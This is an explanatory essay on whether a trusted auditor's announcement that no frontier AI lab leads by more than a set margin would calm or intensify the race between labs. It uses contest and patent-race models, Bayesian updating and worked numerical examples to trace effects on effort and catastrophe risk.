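# Does telling AI labs that nobody is far ahead calm the race or speed it up?

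## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. They compete to reach each advance first, and each knows its own progress far better than its rivals'. Economists have built mathematical models of races like this since at least the 1980s, and in many of those models the results depend on what the racers know about one another. The question here is whether the labs would slow down or speed up if someone they all trusted told them only that no lab leads by more than a stated margin.

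Suppose two labs, A and B, train their models in secret, and an auditor has worked inside both. Its contract lets it publish only whether either lab leads by at least three months, meaning that the follower, at its present pace, would need at least three months to reach the leader's current level. The auditor announces that neither lab leads by that much.

How lab A responds to the news that nobody is far ahead depends on what its managers believed before. If they had heard that B was half a year ahead and had cut safety testing to catch up, they now know that the rumour was wrong and can restore the testing. If they had believed that B was two years ahead and had stopped trying to be first, the same news puts first place within reach. If they had thought that A was well in front and had used that lead to be more cautious, they learn that they do not have the lead that made this possible.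 *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart, and cut corners to win when they discover that they are close.

The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading labs, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for labs to slow how fast they improve their models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, over nine hours that Saturday, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side wants to hold back without some assurance about the other. Amodei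 has since published a second essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes from it principles for AI law that include outside evaluators inside the labs and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

### Contests, effort and safety

In economics, a contest is a game in which players spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize and do not get that effort back if they lose. In a race between AI labs, effort means whatever a lab spends to go faster, which is mostly chips, electricity and engineers' time.

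The simplest textbook contest has two players, a prize worth 100, and a rule that each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A player who expects its rival to spend 16 does best to spend 24. If it expects the rival to spend 64, it does best to spend only 16, because spending more would raise its chance of winning too little to be worth it. Each player's choice is the best reply to the other's only when both spend 25. This is the equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing its choice while the other kept the same one. Together they spend half the value of the prize.

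A lab cannot see its rival's spending, so it has to respond to the effort it expects from that rival. News about the gap between them changes what it expects.

Real races also involve luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues capture this with a parameter they call decisiveness, *m*, which measures how surely a small lead in performance wins. If *k* is a player's performance, player 1 beats player 2 with probability

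e^(*m*·*k*₁) / (e^(*m*·*k*₁) + e^(*m*·*k*₂)).

A lead of one unit wins about 73 times in 100 when *m* is 1, and more than 99 times in 100 when *m* is 5. The authors expect low decisiveness where researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high decisiveness where a new technology refines an existing one.

In this model, two states race for a dangerous technology. Each has a fixed capability *x* and chooses only a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the share of possible caution that it takes, not how much to spend. More caution slows it down, since its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology and, with probability 1 − *s*, causes a disaster that hits everyone equally. Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − η, where η (enmity) is how much a player minds that outcome.

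A race can become more dangerous even if no lab spends more. A lab that learns it is level with its rival might keep the same budget but skip a month of testing. We need to consider effort and safety separately, because a message that reduces labs' effort may not make them more careful.

### What a lab learns from a message

A disclosure policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that specifies what to announce for every possible gap between competitors. *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (Aoyagi, 2010) formalizes this idea using two workers who compete for a promotion over two stages. After the first stage, only their employer sees who is ahead and by how much. The employer then makes the public announcement the rule requires, and the workers decide how hard to work in the second stage.

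We can think of such a rule as dividing the possible gaps between labs into ranges, with one announcement for each range. If a single range covers every possible gap, the announcement is always the same and nobody learns anything from it. For labs, this amounts to secrecy, because each knows its own position and nothing about its rival's. If every gap has its own announcement, the result is exact disclosure, and everyone learns the size of the gap and who leads.

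Coarse disclosure lies in between. The auditor in the example sets one threshold, *b*, of three months, and does not say who is ahead. If the lead is shorter than *b*, the auditor sends the close message, that nobody leads by *b* or more. Otherwise it sends the wide message, that somebody does.

Suppose A's managers start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that B leads by three months or more, a 30 per cent chance that the labs are within three months of each other, and a 20 per cent chance that A leads by three months or more. When they receive one of the auditor's two messages, they update these beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence. They multiply the probability of each possibility by the probability that the auditor would send that message if the possibility were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

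After the close message, only the middle possibility remains. After the wide message, the possibilities at 50 and 20 per cent remain, and rescaling them to add up to 100 gives 71 and 29. The probability A gives to B being far ahead has therefore risen from 50 to 71 per cent, even though the auditor has not named a leader.

A gave the wide message a 70 per cent chance, and 70 per cent of 71 is about 50, the level at which A's fear started. Under any disclosure policy, the beliefs a lab might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the belief it began with. An auditor therefore cannot write a rule that reassures A whatever the gap turns out to be, because if the close message relieves A's fear, the wide message must deepen it.

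So a close message carries information only if the auditor could have sent a wide one. If the auditor always announced that nobody led by three months, whether or not it was true, A's managers would stay at 50, 30 and 20. An honest auditor with a ten-year threshold would tell them little more, because the labs already knew that nobody led by ten years.

Silence works in the same way. Aoyagi describes an employer who reveals the exact difference in scores when it is smaller than *b* and otherwise reveals nothing. Workers who hear nothing know that the gap is at least *b*. With a real auditor, silence is harder to interpret because the report may be late. Suppose A thinks the auditor publishes only close messages, and does so 80 per cent of the time when one is due. Silence then raises A's fear from 50 per cent to about 66 per cent, most of the way to the level an explicit wide message would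 produce.

Unlike Aoyagi's workers, who do not know how well they did in the first stage, a lab knows its own position. When A hears the close message, it can tell that B is within three months of it, ahead or behind. Aoyagi treats contestants who know their own scores as a harder case, because players with different information may choose different efforts.

### Who could send the message

A rival could reveal information, but only about its own progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that has found proof that one of its systems is dangerous and must decide whether to warn the public. Defenders can use the warning to protect themselves. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor may take the warning as a sign of progress and start its next research push sooner. The most advanced labs lose the most when a competitor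 speeds up, so they stay silent more often. Because the competitor knows this, it infers less progress from a voluntary warning than it would from a compulsory one.

In Ding's model, the competitor chases only some of the time. If it always chased, so many advanced labs would stay silent that a warning would no longer signal much progress, and chasing would not be worthwhile. The competitor's actions have to fit its beliefs, and its beliefs have to fit what the other lab does. Economists call this a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and Aoyagi, Ding, and Emery-Xu and colleagues all look for one.

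A sender has to see into both labs to announce the gap itself. Amodei's proposal would partly allow this, since it asks every frontier lab to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Amodei's plan has the evaluators check safety practices and report incidents, not compare labs, but a team that worked inside two labs could hardly avoid forming a view of the gap between them.

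Such a team may not be able to publish everything it finds. The evaluation group METR has already worked inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR freely share its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence behind them, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A short statement such as "nobody leads by three months" might pass a similar review where a table of results would not. It is less clear whether a lab would agree to publish the statement, since its competitors would also learn that the race is close.

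In the newest arrangements, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have voluntarily agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These arrangements do not yet provide a common auditor. If each company picks its own, no auditor will know how far apart the companies are unless the auditors share what they have seen.

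A government could do the pooling. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) considers what happens when labs report dangerous capabilities to state AI safety institutes before release, and warns that leaks could push developers to rush. It proposes tighter secrecy as capabilities grow, up to classifying the information. Governments also have their own stake in the race. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America cannot pause because China will not (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). If an administration with that view told labs that nobody was far ahead, they might wonder what it wanted them to do.

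That suspicion bears on the assumption Aoyagi calls most crucial to the tournament model, that the sender commits to its rule before it sees the gap. Without that commitment, a sender who wanted effort would always choose whichever message produced the most, and the workers would realise this and learn nothing from the message. A sender who wanted calm would have the same problem. Aoyagi's best remedy is to give the job to someone with no direct stake in how hard the contestants work. This is a reason to prefer an auditor to a government department, and to prefer an auditor that publishes its threshold before it sees the gap.

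### An aim turned round

Aoyagi defines the best policy as the one that gets the most effort out of the workers, as an employer with a promotion to award naturally would. Much of the economics of contests also studies how prizes and information can make people try harder. Someone who worries about AI labs wants a lower risk of disaster, and will often want less effort. Part of the theory also applies to that goal, because Aoyagi's proof identifies the policy that draws the least effort as well as the one that draws the most.

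The reversal is not complete, though, because risk can fall even when effort rises. Ding judges disclosure by the chance of an accident, and finds that a warning can make a rival speed up and still leave the world safer. A warning is guaranteed to make the world safer when the lab's only reason to give it is to prevent an accident that would hurt the lab as well, because such a lab warns only if the protection outweighs the extra danger from the rival speeding up. If there is also an outside reward for reporting, the guarantee can fail, because some labs will report for the reward.

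These models all have two players, like most formal work on the subject, but the frontier has more than two labs. With two labs, the message that nobody is far ahead describes the whole race, but with six it describes only the gap between first and second. A lab in fifth place, a year behind, would learn that the leaders are close together but nothing about its own chances of catching them, and a two-player model can't show how it would respond.

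## How the size of a lead changes effort

Telling labs that nobody is far ahead affects the race by changing how large each lab believes the gap is. To predict how a lab will respond, we need to know how hard competitors work at each size of gap when they can all see it. Economists have studied this for more than forty years, mostly to understand patent races, but their models differ on which size of gap produces the most effort.

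### A head start when everyone pays

The simplest case is the all-pay auction, a contest in which the player with the higher total bid wins and both players pay what they bid. Decisiveness is at its maximum here because even the smallest margin guarantees a win. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and one player has a head start of 0.4, which it has already spent and which counts towards its total. Its rival starts from zero.

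*Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) describes the equilibrium, in which each player adds nothing with probability 0.4, equal to the size of the head start. Otherwise, the player picks a total between 0.4 and 1, with every total in that range equally likely.

We can check that neither player would gain by doing something else. Suppose the follower raises its total to 0.7. The leader stays at 0.4 with probability 0.4 and ends up between 0.4 and 0.7 with probability 0.3, so the follower wins 70 per cent of the time. On average it collects 0.7, which equals the effort it put in. The same is true for any other total above 0.4, so the follower breaks even whether it fights or gives up. The leader would also win 70 per cent of the time with a total of 0.7, but it would need to add only 0.3 to get there. Its average net gain would be 0.4, the same as if it added nothing.

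With a head start of 0.4, the follower spends 0.42 on average and the leader 0.18, for a total of 0.6 in new spending. With a head start of 0.1, each player adds nothing only 10 per cent of the time. The follower then spends 0.495 on average and the leader 0.405, for a total of 0.9. Level players would spend 0.5 each on average. In every case, total new spending equals 1 minus the head start.

Economists call this fall in spending the discouragement effect, and it occurs in both players. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that the follower sees little chance of winning and resists less, so the leader can win with less effort. The effect may be smaller in practice than in theory. When Goel and colleagues ran the auction in a laboratory, small head starts did not discourage players, and larger ones discouraged them less than the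 theory predicts.

### When a small lead ends the race

In the auction, the players respond to the head start only once. In a race that lasts years, each can react to the other, and a small lead can then have a much larger effect. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. Neither can research faster than the other, so the firm that started first remains more likely to win as long as it continues. The patent is worth enough to cover one firm's research, but if both firms continued until the discovery, each would expect to lose money. Under these assumptions the follower drops out at once, however short the other firm's head start.

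The argument works backwards from later in the race. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable only once a firm has enough experience. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. After that the leader would never stop, and the follower, still facing a loss, would have to. The follower expects this, so it quits at the beginning to avoid wasting money.

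The follower quits even though discovery is partly luck and it might have found the invention first. A chance of winning is not enough to keep it in the race if it can never become the favourite. So the paper looks at races in which a follower can leapfrog, meaning overtake the leader before the end. In one, the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on a design they can patent. A follower that makes the preliminary invention first jumps ahead and may drive the old leader out. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower may still quit at the start, stay for a limited time, or carry on unless the leader makes the preliminary invention early.

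A follower can also leapfrog the leader by making a move the leader can't see until later. In the paper's model, two firms each have a fixed number of steps to take. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost of one, and it sees its rival's move only after the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the firm that went further wins, and a tie is decided at random.

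Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5, two steps cost 20, and the leader is one step from the finish. If the firms are level, both take two steps, because a firm that took only one would lose. They spend 40 in total. If the follower is one step behind, both firms vary their choices. If the leader always took one step, the follower would take two and tie. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit, and the leader could have won with one. In equilibrium the leader takes two steps 60 per cent of the time and one step otherwise, while the follower takes two steps 30 per cent of the time and otherwise quits. Together they spend 20 on average. If the follower is two steps behind, it cannot catch up, so it quits and the leader takes one step and wins at a cost of 5.

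A follower two steps behind still quits when the prize is larger. But firms that are level start sprinting further from the finish, and a leader one step ahead sprints more often to protect its position.

The follower one step behind has a chance only because the leader notices too late that it has sped up. If the firms could observe each other twice as often, the follower would compete only when it was half a step behind or closer, and as the delay shrank to nothing, any lead would end the race. AI labs also learn of each other's progress late, because they use new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in its model of AI firms that have agreed to slow down. In that model, a longer delay makes breaking the agreement more tempting, because a firm that does so can build a bigger lead before the others respond.

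### When the follower keeps going

In these races the follower either sprints or drops out, whereas in real industries firms often trail for years. The result depends partly on how much luck is involved. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race without luck and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Their later paper, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), makes progress random. In that model the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

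Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), contains a version simple enough to solve completely. In this tug-of-war, the first player to get a given number of stages ahead wins the prize. A player that works harder is more likely to complete the next stage first, but each increase in speed costs more than the last. A player that leads by *n* stages (*n* is negative if it trails) exerts 2^(−*n*(*n*−1)/2) times the effort it would if the players were level.

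| Gap in stages | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader completes the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 8/9 |

A player's effort in this model equals how much its expected payoff would rise if it gained one stage on its rival. When the players are level, the next stage decides which of them becomes the favourite, so it is worth a lot to both. A player three stages ahead has nearly won and gains little from a fourth. Its rival gains even less, because cutting the gap to two stages would still leave it far behind.

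The follower never gives up entirely, because a run of luck could still put it ahead. Vickers also considers the same winning distance split into many smaller stages. Luck then matters less, and a given lead cuts effort much more sharply, which brings the model closer to the 1983 result.

Vickers thought that few real competitions resemble a tug-of-war, so the thesis goes on to a race in which the first player to complete three stages wins. This model is useful here because a lab knows its own progress and is uncertain only about its rival's. With effort measured in units where the prize is 1, a player with two stages left works at 0.31 if its rival has three left, 0.36 if the rival also has two, and 0.25 if the rival has one. Its effort is highest when the players are level, but not by much. A player with one stage left works at 0.17 if its rival has three left, 0.38 if the rival has two,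 and 0.67 if the rival also has one. Close to the finish, finding out that a rival is level rather than two stages behind makes a player work about four times as hard.

The 1987 paper finds this pattern in a race to a finishing line only under certain conditions, and *Racing Under Uncertainty*, which reworks the model in continuous time, finds similar discouragement in some cases. The race to sequence the human genome does not fit the pattern, which implies that the underdog in such a multistage race should give way. Celera Genomics began as the underdog but, according to Doraszelski (2003), beat the publicly funded Human Genome Project to a draft in 2000.

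Laboratory experiments only partly support the theory. In Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty*, which tested the 1987 model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the end of the race, as the theory predicts, but that may only reflect a general tendency for players to invest more the further they had got.

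### Whether a lead lasts

Discouragement also depends on how much a lead is worth later. In a tug-of-war, each battle a player wins counts until its rival wins one back, so an early lead can keep growing. Deng and colleagues prove that the follower in such a contest eventually gives up, even if the finish is still very far off. They also study a contest in which the prize goes to the first player to win a certain number of battles in a row. There, one loss erases the leader's progress, so the follower always has a reason to fight. As the required run gets longer, total effort rises to almost the full value of the prize. Both players also keep trying in a tug-of-war that sometimes resets to level at random.

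If every lab starts afresh with each new generation of models, today's gap and news about it should have little effect on effort. But if a leading lab can use its AI to improve its next AI, leads will tend to grow, and the gap should matter a great deal.

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, models a race with no finishing line. Two firms keep innovating, at a pace that depends partly on luck, and what matters is how many more innovations one has than the other. In general, competition is not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead that a further push could put its rival out of reach for a long time. It also invests when it is behind, to retake the lead and stop its rival from getting out of reach. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, treat this as the opposite of the 1987 result. The results differ because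 Hörner's firms are competing for a lasting lead rather than a single prize, and when they are close, neither is about to gain or lose such a lead.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008), in *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, ran an experiment on races that could continue indefinitely. Small changes to the set-up were enough to switch the theoretical prediction from lasting competition to one entrenched leader. The subjects' behaviour was much less sensitive to these changes, and they still invested most when they were close to each other.

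### What a close message should do

If labs behave like bidders in the all-pay auction, a close message makes them spend more. Players who had thought that the gap was 0.4 and learn that it is 0.1 raise their new spending from 0.6 to 0.9. (A wide message would push spending the other way, so judging the auditor's policy means weighing both.)

In the 1983 race with delayed observation, the effect of a "close" message depends on the threshold *b* that the auditor sets. If *b* is two steps, both firms learn from the message that neither is far enough behind to quit, and both stay in. If *b* is six steps, the message covers many gaps at which the follower would give up, so it may not persuade a discouraged firm to return. Nobody knows how far behind an AI lab would have to be before it stopped trying to be first.

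Where leapfrogging is impossible, the race ends because the follower knows it is behind. Exact disclosure would end such a race, but if two labs were told only that nobody is far ahead, both might keep racing, since each could think it was slightly in front. The message could also revive effort that had declined under secrecy. Bimpikis and colleagues point out that when competitors know the goal is reachable but hear nothing about each other, they grow more pessimistic over time because they assume somebody else must have made progress.

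The 1987 model also predicts more effort after labs are told the race is close, and Vickers's figures suggest that the increase would be modest early in a race and large near the end. Hörner's model, by contrast, suggests that effort would fall. A lab that was spending heavily because it thought it could soon leave its rival far behind would learn that it could not, and a lab afraid of being left behind could relax. The calm would not last long if one of them then began to pull away.

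A lab told that the race is close may be slightly ahead or slightly behind, and the models disagree about which position makes a player ease off. In the auction, the leader eases off. A head start of 0.1 lowers its new spending by about a fifth compared with a level contest, from 0.5 to 0.405, because its past spending still counts and it needs less to stay in front. The follower's spending falls by only 1 per cent. In the tug-of-war, a player one stage ahead works as hard as it would if level, while its rival works half as hard, because the next stage is worth twice as much to the leader.

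The models differ less on what each position is worth. In the auction, a leader with a thin lead expects a net gain of 0.1. A follower expects only to break even, however far behind it is, both in the auction and in the 1983 race with delayed observation. Fudenberg and colleagues don't claim this always holds, and they expect that a follower could profit if discovery were uncertain enough and the delay long enough. But if the result is roughly right, a lab with a thin lead has something to protect, while a lab slightly behind is so close to indifferent between competing and quitting that an impatient investor could decide which it does.

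## Effort after the message is heard

In most race models, labs work harder after hearing that the race is close and ease off after hearing that the gap is wide. The overall effect on the race therefore depends on how strongly labs react to each message and how often each message is sent. Aoyagi's tournament is simple enough for us to calculate this effect exactly.

In both stages, each worker chooses an effort *a* and gets a score equal to *a* plus luck. The gap after the first stage, *x*, is the first worker's score minus the second's, and the employer makes an announcement about it, *f*(*x*). The worker with the higher total score wins a prize worth 1. For a lab, we can think of *a* as the progress it buys in the second stage and the cost *c*(*a*) as what it pays.

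Suppose both workers know *x*. A little extra effort in the second stage changes the result only if the contest would otherwise have ended in a near tie. If both work equally hard, their efforts cancel out, and a near tie happens only if the difference in their second-stage luck almost exactly offsets the gap *x*. Let φ be the density of that difference, which in the standard case is a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. A little extra effort then raises a worker's chance of winning by φ(*x*) per unit.

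When two workers are nearly tied, the gap is equally small for both, so the leader and the follower gain equally from trying harder. They also have the same costs, so they choose the same effort. This differs from Vickers's tug-of-war, in which the leader works harder than the follower.

Workers who hear only a message have to average φ(*x*) over all the gaps that fit it. Each then adds effort until the marginal cost, *c*′(*a*), which is the cost of a little more effort, equals that average:

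*c*′(*a*) = E[φ(*x*) | *f*(*x*)].

### Why the average stays put

Now weight each message by its probability and add up. The average of the averages is the overall average of φ(*x*), however the employer has divided the gaps into messages:

E[*c*′(*a*)] = E[φ(*x*)].

The average marginal cost of effort does not depend on the disclosure rule, so it is the same under secrecy, coarse disclosure and exact disclosure. If one message raises the expected value of extra effort, another has to lower it, which is also why an auditor cannot write a rule that always reassures.

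If effort costs *a*²/2, marginal cost is *a*, and average effort doesn't change either. Suppose that *x* and the difference in second-stage luck both follow the standard normal distribution, and that the threshold *b* is 1. Under secrecy, both labs choose an effort of 0.282. The close message is due 68 per cent of the time and raises effort to 0.348. The wide message lowers it to 0.140, so the weighted average is still 0.282.

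Changing the threshold changes how this average is spread between the two messages.

| Threshold *b* | Chance of a close message | Effort after a close message | Effort after a wide message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.383 | 0.219 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.348 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.294 | 0.029 |

If the auditor sets a strict threshold for calling the race close, it rarely sends that message, but effort rises by about a third when it does. With a loose threshold, the message raises effort by only 4 per cent, but in the rare cases when the auditor can't send it, effort falls by 90 per cent.

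The auditor can't avoid this by publishing only close messages. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the auditor publishes 80 per cent of the close messages that are due, and nothing else. Labs that hear nothing then choose an effort of 0.203, because silence is partly a sign of a wide gap, and average effort is again 0.282.

Whether hearing that the race is close raises effort depends on the shape of φ, the distribution of the difference in the two labs' luck. Aoyagi notes that the usual intuition, that closer contests draw more effort, fails if φ has two humps instead of one. For instance, suppose everyone knows that one of the labs is about to make a breakthrough worth 2 units, but nobody knows which. Ordinary luck also shifts the difference between them, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the labs are level, the breakthrough will probably decide the race however hard they work. If one lab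 is 2 units ahead and the other makes the breakthrough, the race ends nearly level, so effort matters a great deal.

In that case, with the same threshold of 1, effort is 0.072 under secrecy, 0.009 after a close message and 0.207 after a wide one. Here labs put in less effort when they hear that nobody is far ahead and more when they hear that somebody is, but average effort across the two messages is still 0.072.

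### When going faster gets harder

Average effort stays the same only if marginal cost rises linearly with effort. If marginal cost is instead *a* + *a*², where *a* is effort, it rises faster as effort increases. Effort is then 0.229 under secrecy, 0.273 after a close message and 0.124 after a wide one. The average with messages is 0.226, about 1.4 per cent lower than under secrecy. Labs respond less to the close message because marginal cost is already high at their level of effort.

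Aoyagi turns this into a general rule. If marginal cost is convex (rises ever more steeply), secrecy draws the most effort and exact disclosure the least. If it is concave (rises ever more gently), the order reverses. Coarse disclosure falls between them in both cases. With a marginal cost of *a* + *a*², exact disclosure lowers average effort by about 2 per cent, and a single threshold achieves most of that reduction. With a marginal cost of √*a*, the auditor's two messages raise average effort by 12 per cent.

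The curve may also change from convex at low effort to concave at high effort. Aoyagi finds that in some such cases, an employer gets more effort by announcing only whether the gap has passed a threshold than by saying nothing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers. It assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the pace of progress. If computing power has a constant price, a lab must therefore pay four times as much to go twice as fast. Cost is then quadratic in pace, and in that case messages about who is ahead do not change the average pace.

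But a lab that already runs every chip it has can't go faster until it gets more. If effort in the quadratic example is capped at 0.30, the labs still choose 0.282 under secrecy. After the close message they would choose 0.348 but are held to 0.30, while after the wide message they drop to 0.140 as before. Average effort falls to 0.249, 12 per cent below its level under secrecy. The closer the labs are to the cap before the auditor's message, the less a close message can raise effort to offset the drop after a wide one.

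In other kinds of contest, a different quantity stays fixed. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies two teams that fight a series of battles, each an all-pay auction between one player from each side. The team that wins most of the battles takes the prize, and the players fight every battle even after one team has won a majority.

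In their three-battle example, the third battle is equally likely to decide everything or nothing. Players who don't know the score treat it as worth half the prize. Players who do know spend heavily if it is decisive and nothing if it isn't, and their average spending is the same as that of players who don't know. But if output grows with the square root of spending, as progress does in Gan's model, players who don't know the score always produce 71 per cent of what they would in a decisive battle. Players who do know produce 100 per cent half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 50 per cent, so disclosure cuts average output in that battle by 29 per cent.

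With the same quadratic cost, disclosure leaves average progress unchanged in Aoyagi's noisy tournament and lowers it in Chen and colleagues' auction. Players' spending is proportional to the stake in the auction. In the tournament, marginal cost is proportional to the stake, so spending rises with the square of the stake. A race that the better lab is sure to win should look more like the auction, and one with a lot of luck more like the tournament.

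*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) suggests that, more generally, unchanged effort is a special case. In its model, each player receives a private signal about their own type, which determines their costs. Except at one neutral point, any signal that changes the spread of players' cost estimates also changes average effort.

A lab can also learn about its own ability from news about the gap. In *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, Ederer (2010) models contestants who differ in ability but do not know by how much. He finds that Aoyagi's rule about cost curves still holds if ability simply adds to a contestant's score. Effort responds more strongly to the gap, however, because a contestant who is behind has a deficit to make up and also has reason to expect to lose more ground.

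The result changes if ability multiplies effort instead. In the simplest version of this model, a contestant that learns it is ahead concludes that its effort is productive and works harder, while the one behind eases off. With quadratic costs, the news leaves average effort unchanged but raises average output, because more of the effort now comes from the abler contestant. A message that names no leader shifts much less effort to the abler contestant. For someone who wants a slower race, that is an advantage of coarse disclosure over exact disclosure, even if total effort is the same under both.

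### From effort to risk

Suppose harm grows with the square of effort, so that a lab going twice as fast is four times as dangerous. In the quadratic example with a threshold of 1, the auditor's close message then raises harm by 52 per cent compared with secrecy, and its wide message cuts harm by 75 per cent. Because the close message is sent more than twice as often as the wide one, expected harm rises by 12 per cent even though average effort is unchanged.

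Messages may raise expected harm even when they lower average effort. With the marginal cost of *a* + *a*², they lower average effort by 1.4 per cent but raise expected harm by 6 per cent. With the ceiling of 0.30, they lower expected harm by 15 per cent, because labs can no longer race much harder but can still slow down.

Swings in effort also raise the labs' costs. In the quadratic example, costs rise with the square of effort, so the labs' average cost is 12 per cent higher for the same progress, and each still wins half the time. *When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* finds that a policy of releasing information always leaves the contestants worse off, which gives labs a reason other than secrecy to resist an auditor. It also finds that the timing of a report affects how much total effort changes but not whether it rises or falls. The change is largest when the report comes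 at some point after the halfway mark.

It is an open question whether harm grows faster than effort. In one of the models in *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the danger per year proportional to the speed of technological development raised to the power ζ. Going twice as fast halves the time spent on each advance, so it raises the total danger only if the danger per year more than doubles, which requires ζ to be above 1. The same threshold applies to an auditor whose quarterly reports make labs alternate between fast and slow without changing their average speed. If ζ is 2, the swings in the example add 12 per cent to the danger. If ζ is 1, they add nothing, and below 1 they reduce it.

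In the model with ζ equal to 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk, like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, and developing technologies faster doesn't change that risk. If society also spends as much on safety as it should, speeding up reduces danger over a wider range of ζ. In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero, because technological progress also helps protect against existing dangers. So a message that slows everyone down doesn't necessarily make them safer.

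Gan's model follows AI through a "takeoff", from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that outperform the best human experts in every field. In the model, going slowly is safer mainly because safety research has more time to accumulate. Using an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan assumes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 per cent of the time. Shortening the takeoff by one more month adds 0.083 to the cumulative hazard at that pace, but only 0.0025 at the pace the labs would choose jointly.

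Harm seems to rise much faster than effort here, but that depends on how we measure effort. Suppose that labs have a two-thirds chance of hearing a close message and taking 18 months, and otherwise hear a wide message and take 55 months. In Gan's calibration, taking 55 months carries a 12 per cent risk. The average risk is 54 per cent. The table compares this with a steady takeoff that has the same average. The first risk is Gan's own figure, and the others are interpolated from Gan's results.

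| What stays the same on average | Length of the steady takeoff | Risk of the steady takeoff | Average risk with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff | 30 months | 47% | 54% |
| Pace of progress | 23 months | about 63% | 54% |
| Share of computing power used for research | 20 months | about 70% | 54% |

The messages add risk only if they leave the average length of the takeoff unchanged. Aoyagi's quadratic case instead holds the average pace fixed, and then the messages lower the risk. Near racing speed, most of the risk is already present, so going slightly faster adds little, while an occasional very slow takeoff avoids a great deal. The effect would reverse for labs that were already being careful, because in Gan's model risk rises steeply with pace at slow speeds.

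### When labs are wrong about each other

All these averages depend on the contestants starting with "the same and correct prior beliefs". Ederer states this assumption explicitly for beliefs about ability, and Aoyagi's result also needs it for beliefs about the gap. A lab's expectations average out over the messages only if it knows how likely each message is.

Suppose two labs believe that the race is close with probability *p*, when the true probability is *q*. Let *C* be their effort after a close message and *W* their effort after a wide one. If marginal cost rises in a straight line, their effort under secrecy is *pC* + (1 − *p*)*W*. Once the auditor starts reporting, average effort is *qC* + (1 − *q*)*W*, because the messages follow the true odds and not the labs' odds. The auditor therefore changes average effort by

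(*q* − *p*)(*C* − *W*).

In the first example, *C* is 0.348, *W* is 0.140 and the race is close 68 per cent of the time. If the labs think it is close 90 per cent of the time, their effort under secrecy is 0.327, and the auditor lowers the average by 14 per cent, to 0.282. If they think it is close only 40 per cent of the time, their effort under secrecy is 0.223, and the auditor raises the average by 26 per cent.

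Labs that overestimate their rivals' progress can make either mistake. If such a lab leads by a wide margin, it will think the race is close. Learning the truth would make it ease off, like a player near the end of Vickers's three-stage race who finds that its rival is two stages behind. But the auditor would calm this lab by reporting that the gap is wide, since a report that the race is close would confirm its fear.

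A lab that is level with its rival but overestimates it will think it is behind. Suppose each of two level labs is almost certain that the other is 3 units ahead. In the first example, each would choose an effort below 0.01, because it would expect extra work to almost never change the result. The news that nobody leads by more than 1 unit would raise both labs' effort to about 0.35. The closer a lab was to giving up, the more the news raises its effort.

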